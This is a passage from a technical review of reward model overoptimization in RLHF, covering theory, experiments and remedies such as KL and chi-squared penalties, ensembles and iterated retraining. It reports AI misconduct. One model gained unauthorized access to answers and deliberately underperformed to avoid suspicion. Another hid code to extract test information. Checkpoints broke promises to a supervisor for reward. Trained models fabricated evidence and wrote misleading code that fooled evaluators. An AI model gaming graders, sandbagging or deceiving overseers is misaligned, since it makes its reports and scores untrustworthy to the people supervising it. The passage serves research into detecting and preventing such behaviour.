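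These policies bring no true gain if true quality is light-tailed. In that case, a policy's average quality can't rise much unless the policy diverges measurably from the starting policy. As the divergence shrinks to zero, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while true quality ends up no higher than the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them, and the researchers think the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both grow.

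They also prove a result for selecting answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected answers returns to the average before selection as the threshold rises. Moderate selection can still help, so quality can rise and then fall, but errors of this kind don't push it below where it started.

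Measurements suggest that real reward models mostly lack such tails. The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama 2 chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for the smaller model and for Starling on the Llama text, but Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

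They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable. Using it in 1% of answers would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. These tests measured total reward, not error, and covered only two models, but they give little reason to think heavy tails caused the declines observed so far.

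### When people prefer the wrong answer

A reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would still reproduce their mistakes. Raters sometimes approve flawed answers for being long, assertive or flattering, so a reward model can learn to score these traits highly even from accurate records of what raters chose. Optimization may then produce answers that raters like more but are no better.

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 7B answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote Python programs. They trained both models with PPO. For reading, they used either a general reward model trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, or one trained on human judgments of similar arguments.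 A program received the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, which were meant to resemble the simple tests that people tended to write.

Thirty-five evaluators from a freelancing site then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Correctness barely changed after training, but the evaluators approved more outputs. The table also shows how often they accepted wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

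| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the starting model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. The trained coding model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators devised. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the starting model's, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. When the researchers trained directly on correctness, the models became more accurate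 and misled people much less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the choices and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. The policy received only the beginning of the passage. They used GPT-4o to check these shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88% as lacking the information needed to answer. A policy that can't find the right answer can improve its score only by making its answers sound better. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

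Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. In the original setup, the proxy reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passage to both models, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the proxy reward. When they cut the text as in the original setup but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling. Missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the new model or prompts must have helped remove the decline. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the other two setups.

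The original researchers replied that they had limited the information intentionally. They argued that people with little time can't check long passages either, and that many training systems shorten their inputs. This is a reasonable defense of studying weak supervision, but the original paper did not mention the missing passages and presented its setup as standard practice. The evaluators did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The experiment is still good evidence that training against a grader that can't check the facts makes wrong answers more persuasive, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in well-run RLHF.

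### Deliberate exploitation

None of these explanations requires a policy to know that a reward model exists. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 policies too weak to manipulate one on purpose, but some recent models do reason about how they will be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. When the evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face.

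The study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, measures reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model can engage in reward hacking without being reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's summary of the work, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without ever considering how its work is graded. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as the grader rewards good behavior.

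To tell a reward-seeking model from one that wants to help, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure is the difference in behavior between the copies:

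grader gap = rate of a behavior when the grader prefers it and users oppose it − rate when the preferences are reversed

The method requires a conflict between what the grader and users prefer. In early experiments that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it, so a model that followed the grader could have been trying to please the user. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or realize it was being tested. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

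They then applied it to checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other parties changed less. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

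Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to hack its rewards had a gap of 86. The gap changed far less in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had learned to hack less thoroughly.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. However, the trend varied between evaluations, and the o3 checkpoints were not the released model. The study did not track true quality during a run, so it doesn't show how much of any decline comes from deliberate exploitation. It also covered graders for automatically checked coding tasks, not reward models trained on human preferences.

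Deliberate exploitation could still make a decline start sooner. In the five-output example, optimization could only make outputs more likely if the starting policy already produced them. A policy that can work out what its grader checks might find an exploit that the starting policy would almost never have produced by chance, and might look for a new one when the grader changes.

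## Do penalties, early stopping or better reward models prevent it?

Limiting how hard a policy optimizes a fixed reward model usually ends training near the peak in true quality without making the peak much higher. Better reward models can raise the peak, but policies still exploit the errors that remain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides remedies in much the same way and adds a third group, in which the reward model changes along with the policy. The next section covers that group.

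A remedy is useful if it raises the best true quality that a run reaches, or makes it easier to stop training at that point. Only delaying the peak helps little, because halving the learning rate also does that without making the peak any higher.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the most common limit, a KL penalty, at several strengths by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping an unpenalized run at that point. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, widening the gap between proxy and gold, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments.

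Theory gives some reason to expect this. As noted earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). An idealized run without a penalty, in which every step multiplies each answer's probability by the same small power of e^r, passes through those same policies. Stopping that run early therefore produces the same policy as training with a matching penalty. PPO follows this path only roughly, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, which they mostly left at default values. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

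Later experiments are compatible with the idea that a penalty acts like early stopping. It helps if the run would otherwise go far past its peak, and does harm if it holds the policy short of the peak. When Coste and colleagues trained against single reward models with a quarter of the labels flipped, a penalty of 0.2 eliminated the decline but substantially lowered the final gold reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate.

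### Finding the place to stop

Early stopping cannot raise the peak, and it requires some measurement of the true reward. For best-of-n, one batch of measurements can be enough. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses a sample of answers with known proxy and true rewards to find the best n. Testing every n separately is unnecessary because best-of-n only changes how often each of the starting policy's answers appears. With u again the proxy rank of an answer, from 0 to 1, differentiating the average true reward with respect to n gives

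rate of change = average of (true reward) · (1/n + log u)

where the average is over the selected answers. The peak is where this equals zero.

The estimate gets worse as n grows because it depends more on a few top-ranked answers. With 1,000 measured answers and n = 500, the top-ranked one carries about 40% of the weight. A trainer who has already sampled too many answers can use soft best-of-n instead, which picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λr). The choice is nearly random when λ is small and becomes ordinary best-of-n when λ is large.

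After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers that the starting policy would almost never have produced, so the trainer has to measure true quality again at each checkpoint.

### Chi-squared penalties

A different penalty can change which policies a run reaches, not just where it stops. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that developers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward on ordinary behavior. They measure this with the correlation between the two rewards over the starting policy's outputs, written ρ here. Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence:

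χ² = average of (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) − 1)

The average is over the trained policy's outputs. The training objective is

maximize: average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the starting policy. The better the proxy tracks the true reward at the start, the weaker the penalty.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself, so χ² grows much faster when training makes rare outputs more likely. Suppose training raises the share of one answer to 10%. If the starting policy gave that answer once in 1,000 samples, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats and χ² is 9.8. If it gave the answer once in a million samples, the KL divergence is 1.06 nats, less than three times as large, but χ² is about 10,000. The heavy-tailed exploit described earlier has a χ² of 100, even though its KL divergence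 is only 0.00015 nats.

This difference can raise the peak true reward. Under a KL penalty, the best policy weights each output by an exponential of its score, while under a χ² penalty it weights each output by how far the score exceeds a cutoff and drops everything below the cutoff. In the five-output example from the previous section, true reward peaked at about 0.666 under a KL penalty. A χ² policy with a cutoff of 0.45 produces c 74% of the time, d 22% and e 4%, for a true reward of 0.761. It does better because the starting policy rarely produces d and e. A χ² penalty gives little protection against a harmful output that the starting policy already produces often.

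Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on improvement. With both gains in standard deviations of the starting policy's rewards,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

The proof standardizes both rewards over the starting policy's outputs and writes the proxy as ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder, which has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward over those outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, training can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ², so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) to the proxy gain. The rest must come from the true reward. If ρ = 0.8, χ² = 4 and the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations.

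The bound is of little use at the KL divergences that policies usually reach. Chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so a policy 10 nats from the initial policy has a χ² of at least 22,000. With ρ = 0.8, the bound then guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward has risen by at least 89 standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, the guarantee disappears before the policy reaches 3 nats.

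The measured benefit for language models is small. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and report the median of five runs at the best penalty strength for each method:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

The KL and χ² penalties both prevented a severe decline. Their results differed by 0.13, less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Choosing the best strength required the true reward, although the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths in most tests.

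The method made a larger difference in tasks with many steps, where small changes in behavior can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the starting policy in each dose and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached, as well as in its actions, raised the true reward from the starting policy's −72,600 to −47,600. The usual KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, slightly worse than the starting policy. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

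Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst true reward that is consistent with the known correlation. With g for the proxy gain in standard deviations, their objective reduces to

maximize: ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

Subtracting g² leaves out the part of the policy's movement that the gain in proxy reward accounts for. Across five environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the method from *Correlated Proxies*. This test favors the new method because it optimizes worst-case return.

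### Holding the score at a threshold

Trainers can also tell the policy to reach a certain score and go no further. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two automatic rewards: one for similarity to a reference reply, and one for matching its intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures served as the true reward. They first found the value of each proxy reward at which true reward peaked, which they call the proxy point, then trained with the rule

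minimize: KL divergence from the starting policy, subject to: each average proxy reward = its proxy point

The algorithm gives each proxy reward a weight that changes during training. The weight rises while the average reward is below the threshold and falls while it is above. If the weight becomes negative, it rewards the policy for lowering the average back toward the threshold.

This method ended with a higher true reward than PPO with fixed weights, and stayed more stable when the researchers trained three times as long. Thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results. The best thresholds for the two rewards together also differed from the best for each one alone, because the rewards were correlated. A trainer who combines several reward models therefore can't set the thresholds by finding each model's peak in a separate run.

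Finding the thresholds requires measuring the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to find them, and also tested a search that adjusts them within a single, longer run. The method is therefore a more precise form of early stopping, though it can also improve the balance between several rewards.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested a version of this method on a 7-billion-parameter policy with a single reward model. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Different answers can earn the same average score, so constraining the score doesn't determine the quality of the answers.

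### Staying near the reward model's training data

The same paper proposes a limit based on where the reward model is reliable, a region that may extend far from the starting policy in some directions and only a short way in others. The researchers paired answers that policies wrote during reinforcement learning with answers from the starting policy, then measured how often the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only words that were plausible given the reward model's training data, but on 58.1% when the answers contained implausible words. Answers with implausible words became more common as training went on.

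Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) uses a reward model that also learns to predict the next token in its own training data. When the policy chooses a token that this prediction rules out, BSPO replaces the estimate of future reward with the lowest possible value. It leaves the estimates for other tokens unchanged. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every change from the starting policy, including changes toward answers that the reward model can score accurately.

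The gold reward kept rising throughout training under BSPO with proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and it ended higher than under the other methods. Most of those methods, including KL penalties and ensembles of four reward models, still overoptimized. The gold reward under BSPO also didn't fall at KL divergences where penalized policies had already begun to get worse. This is some of the better evidence that limiting optimization can raise the peak gold reward, but it comes from the method's inventors and mainly from one gold model. BSPO also can't correct a reward model that is wrong about answers like those in its training data, such as one that learned to favor flattery from flattering examples.

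### Bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how its score enters training. They subtract the score of a reference answer, r_ref, which comes from the starting policy, and pass the difference through a sigmoid:

training reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the training reward is the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. The reward rises fastest when the two answers' scores are nearly equal, as they are when training begins, and it cannot exceed 1. Increasing the new answer's lead from 0 to 3 points raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.95. Increasing it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04, so training does little to push the policy toward extreme scores.

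The researchers compared this with seven other remedies by using PPO to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, for one pass through the prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results. The win rates are against the starting policy and are adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Change to training | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 50.0% | 4.56 |
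| No remedy | – | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Sigmoid | Bounds the difference from a reference score | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Min–max | Rescales by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Log-sigmoid | Limits only high scores | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Standardized | Divides by the running standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clipped | Limits scores to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
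| Regularized | Discourages large scores when training the reward model | 0.0% | 1.45 |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.0% | 1.36 |

Clipping failed completely, so a bound on the reward is not enough by itself. The clipping limits move with the running mean, so they probably rose along with the policy's scores and never stopped the policy from raising them further. ODIN's failure is more surprising because it was designed to prevent long-winded answers, yet the policy's answers became about four times as long as the starting policy's.

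These figures come from the end of training, when the run without a remedy had already collapsed, so they exaggerate the benefit for a trainer who keeps the best checkpoint. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has only a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. It mainly extends the period in which the policy is close to its best, so the exact stopping point matters less. In their experiments, the training reward also leveled off during that period, which gave trainers a signal that didn't require measuring true quality.

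The effect varied with the model and algorithm. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed under ordinary PPO after a few thousand steps but stayed stable with the sigmoid, while Qwen3-4B did not collapse either way. The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because very large rewards destabilize PPO's value network, which GRPO lacks. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also contribute, since it magnifies the small differences the sigmoid leaves between high scores. Under PPO, those small differences slow learning because they lower the reward variance.

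### Ensembles and their shared errors

Training several reward models can reveal errors that a single one would hide. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways:

- mean: the average score
- minimum: the lowest score
- variance penalty: the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores

The example below uses three invented reward models and λ = 0.5.

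| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fools one model | 5.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Fools all three | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the correct one, because one model's high score can outweigh the others. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank the correct answer higher. None of the three rules detects the problem with the third answer, because all the models give it similar, wrong scores.

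In the best-of-n experiments, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. There was no overoptimization up to n = 12,500 when using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores, but there was when using the mean score with noisy labels. Some of the improvement comes from avoiding the decline, because Coste and colleagues compared final results, and the single models had often passed their peaks by then.

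Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more data, so developers can combine these improvements. Training five copies of a small reward model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one, but every answer then needs five scores.

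The benefit depends on how independent the errors are. If each of k reward models has errors with variance v, and any two have errors with correlation c, the average of their scores has an error variance of

v · (c + (1 − c)/k)

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance from v to 0.2v. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6v, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 0.5v. In the noise model described earlier, with equal variances for true reward and error, a single reward model gives half a point of true gain for each point of proxy gain. Five models give 0.83 points if their errors are independent and 0.63 if the correlation is 0.5.

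*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, but some kinds of reward hacking continued because every member made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in their later training. The five models in the experiments by Coste and colleagues differed only in their later training, so more varied ensembles might have done even better.

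*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this result. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average approaches the best policy for the members' shared average reward. This is also the best policy for the true reward if the members' errors cancel out. If the members share a bias, adding more of them does not remove it, and the policy approaches the best one for the biased reward.

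### Compressed and adversarially trained reward models

Some researchers try to stop reward models from learning misleading cues in the first place. An information bottleneck makes the reward model compress each answer into a short internal code before scoring it. Training balances two goals:

loss = preference loss + γ · (information about the answer that the code retains)

A larger γ makes the network discard more details that don't help predict people's choices. An incidental feature, such as an unusual phrase that happened to appear in a few preferred answers, is then less likely to affect the score. But the network keeps a cue such as length if it really predicts the choices and no other feature in the code conveys the same information. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses this kind of reward model. The win described earlier over a standard KL-penalized run also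 involved a stopping rule, so it doesn't show whether the reward model raised the peak.

In adversarial training, developers search for answers that a reward model overrates, label them as poor, and retrain the model before using it. Kwa and colleagues carried out the first half of this procedure when they searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. They found little, but reinforcement learning might find exploits that such a search misses. The labels must also come from people or a better grader, because a second reward model with the same errors would rate the bad answers highly too.

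### Why accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. If independent normal noise were the only problem, accuracy would be all they needed. With ρ for the correlation between true reward and score over the answers tested,

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and each point of proxy gain brings ρ² points of true gain. A reward model with 75% accuracy would deliver half of its apparent improvement. One with 65% accuracy would deliver about a fifth, and one with 85% about four fifths.

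Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy predicts results after training. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, each with a different share of its labels flipped. Each model in turn played the gold model and the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and compared it with the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved:

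share achieved = (gold gain from training on the proxy) / (gold gain from training on the gold model)

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, where 1 would mean that the more accurate reward model always gave the better policy. The linear correlation under PPO was 0.64, so accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation. Reward models with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so these correlations are less precise than the number of pairs suggests. The models differed mainly in label noise, while competing reward models in practice differ in size, data and architecture, so accuracy may predict policy quality even less well in practice.

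Accuracy weights every comparison equally, while optimization concentrates on the highest scores. An error on one answer in 1,000, as in the previous section's example, barely lowers accuracy but can ruin a long training run. Accuracy also ignores the size of score differences, which affects how fast a policy learns.

The test answers also predate the training run. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* found that reward models that performed similarly on familiar data could score a trained policy's outputs very differently. Even best-of-n favored answers on which the reward models were more likely to disagree. The fall in agreement from 75.9% to 58.1% in the BSPO experiment is another example, and a benchmark of ordinary answers would have missed it.

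Reward model tests can be made more like the conditions of training. Wen, Lou and colleagues sorted answers by gold reward and checked which comparisons best predicted the outcome. Comparisons between very good and middling answers worked best for PPO, while comparisons between middling and poor answers worked best for best-of-n. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further, so it depends more on how well the reward model ranks the best answers. Using answers from the policy's own starting model didn't consistently help, but collecting more answers per prompt did, even with the same total number of labels.

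A more direct test is to optimize briefly against each candidate reward model and have people or a stronger grader judge the results. Best-of-n sampling takes little compute, but its peak in quality may not match PPO's because the two methods produce different answers. A developer planning a long PPO run would learn more from the outputs of an earlier PPO run, especially those produced after quality began to fall.

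The table compares the remedies by their effects on the peak in true quality.

| Method | Effect on peak height | Effect on peak timing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | None | Ends training near the peak | Repeated measurements of true quality |
| KL penalty | None measurable in the 2022 experiment | True quality levels off sooner | Tuning; too strong a penalty loses quality |
| χ² penalty | Slightly higher than with KL, but within the variation between runs | Prevents the collapse seen without a penalty | Tuning; an extra network for tasks with many steps |
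| Constrained training | Higher than PPO in one small dialogue experiment | Holds the proxy reward near its value at the peak | Preliminary runs or a search using the true reward |
| BSPO | Higher than five alternatives in one set of tests | No decline during those runs | A reward model that also predicts text |
| Sigmoid reward | Little | Keeps quality near the peak for longer | Scores for reference answers |
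| Ensemble with minimum or variance penalty | Higher final quality, partly from avoiding the decline | Delays or prevents the decline; PPO also needs a small KL penalty | Training and running several reward models |
| Larger reward model | Higher | Later | More computing power |

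## Does retraining the reward model on new outputs keep it useful?

Retraining keeps a reward model useful for at least a few rounds, though each round tends to help less than the one before. The usual cycle, called iterated RLHF, has five steps:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Sample new answers from the trained policy.
3. Have people, or a stronger model, compare them.
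4. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons.
5. Resume training the policy, either from where it stopped or from the starting policy.

### What new comparisons reveal

In the earlier length example, a million more comparisons of 100-to-300-word answers would not stop the reward model from favoring padding, because longer answers are better in that range. But people who compare the policy's padded 500-word answers with 300-word ones will choose the shorter ones, and a reward model retrained on those choices can learn that length stops helping.

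Training the policy makes such errors easier to find. Suppose, as before, that the reward model overrates one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers. If labelers compared 1,000 pairs of those answers, only about two pairs would match an overrated answer with an ordinary one. After training, overrated answers make up 96% of the policy's output. If labelers then compare 1,000 of its answers with 1,000 from the starting policy, about 960 of the pairs will expose the error.

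The choice of pairs matters because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in score. Comparing the trained policy's answers with one another shows which of them is best, but gives little evidence of whether they are better than the policy's earlier answers.

### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), to predict the benefit of retraining. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. They assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

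R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the run into k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the final true reward. The table uses the earlier example, with α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.48.

| Rounds | Distance per round | KL divergence per round (nats) | Predicted final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 5.0 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.2 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.3 | 4.28 |

A single round ends at the top of its curve, where further training adds almost nothing. Each of the four shorter rounds ends while the curve is still steep and contributes 1.07. The predicted benefit of an extra round falls from 1.24 for the second to 0.52 for the fourth.

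Both assumptions are doubtful. Distances add up only if each round pushes the policy in much the same direction, but a corrected reward model may partly reverse the previous round's change, for instance by removing padding the policy learned. The coefficients are also likely to change. Retraining with more comparisons should lower β, while a policy that has already improved may have less left to gain. If α stays fixed, retraining does not reduce the kind of error that α reflects, such as independent noise.

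The formula must fail for large k because log k has no upper limit. By the formula, a thousand rounds over the same distance would bring a gain of 14 standard deviations. Because the underlying curve is infinitely steep at the start, shortening the rounds always makes them look more productive. Gao and colleagues expect the law to break down below some minimum distance, which they did not measure.

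An inequality from the section on plateaus gives a rough limit. If gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that moves a distance d can gain at most √2 · d, or about 1.41 per unit of distance. In the example, the formula implies that the first round exceeds that rate once k reaches 13, so the formula has certainly failed by then.

### Four rounds with a gold labeler

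Wolf and colleagues tested iterated training with AlpacaFarm, which divides 52,000 instructions into sets for imitation, comparisons, reinforcement learning and validation. The policy had 410 million parameters and most proxies had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model chose between them. They then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty, measuring gold reward on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

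Retraining substantially reduced the damage from overoptimization. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances for all three ways of choosing the comparisons, provided that the policy restarted from the starting policy each time:

- pooling the comparisons from every round, which worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats
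- using only the latest comparisons
- sampling from all rounds to keep the dataset the same size, which did slightly better than using only the latest

By the fourth round, the proxy trained on pooled comparisons has four times as much data as the first proxy, so the result for the latest comparisons alone better shows the effect of retraining itself. That proxy had no more data than the first one, yet the policy trained on it did much better, so the improvement must have come from which answers the gold model compared. Wolf and colleagues do not report a single round with 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, which would show how much of the further gain from pooling comes from the amount of data alone.

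They also tried keeping the old proxies and averaging their scores or weights. With 70-million-parameter proxies, this was no better than using the newest one. By the fourth round, taking the average or lowest score across rounds did almost as well as pooling when the proxies had 160 million parameters.

The policy each round started from mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the original policy was most reliable, although it discards the progress of earlier rounds. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its outputs had become so similar that a better reward model had little variety to score. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies' weights gave steady improvement on average, but the most severely overoptimized runs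 still did not recover.

The gains from retraining shrank after about three rounds, and average scores did not reflect some of the remaining error. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round.

These results agree with the 2022 prediction that retraining helps and that its benefit diminishes, but they are not a good test of the formula. The formula describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, and its predicted gain depends on stopping each round early. The continuing policy failed here, but Wolf and colleagues ran every round far past its peak. In the arrangement that worked best, the policy started over each round, so the gain came from a better reward model and not from gains accumulated across rounds. A fair test would continue the same policy throughout and divide a fixed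 total distance into one, two or four rounds.

### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so some researchers try to adapt the reward model without them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. For a comparison of answers A and B to prompt x, the weight is

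w = (π(A|x) · π(B|x)) / (π_ref(A|x) · π_ref(B|x))

where π is the current policy and π_ref the one that wrote the answers. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each answer, the comparison counts nine times as much.

Reweighting helps when a reward model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve is most accurate where most of the data lie, and even unlimited data from the starting policy will not make it accurate elsewhere. Reweighting shifts the fit toward the answers the policy now gives. But it cannot supply missing information, so if none of the original answers was longer than 300 words, no weighting will show that 500 words is too long.

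The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold model as the judge. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. Across three seeds, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the reference summaries was 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with three successive reward models. Retraining added about a fifth to the total running time. A separate test with one seed shows where the gain came from:

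| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value network | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
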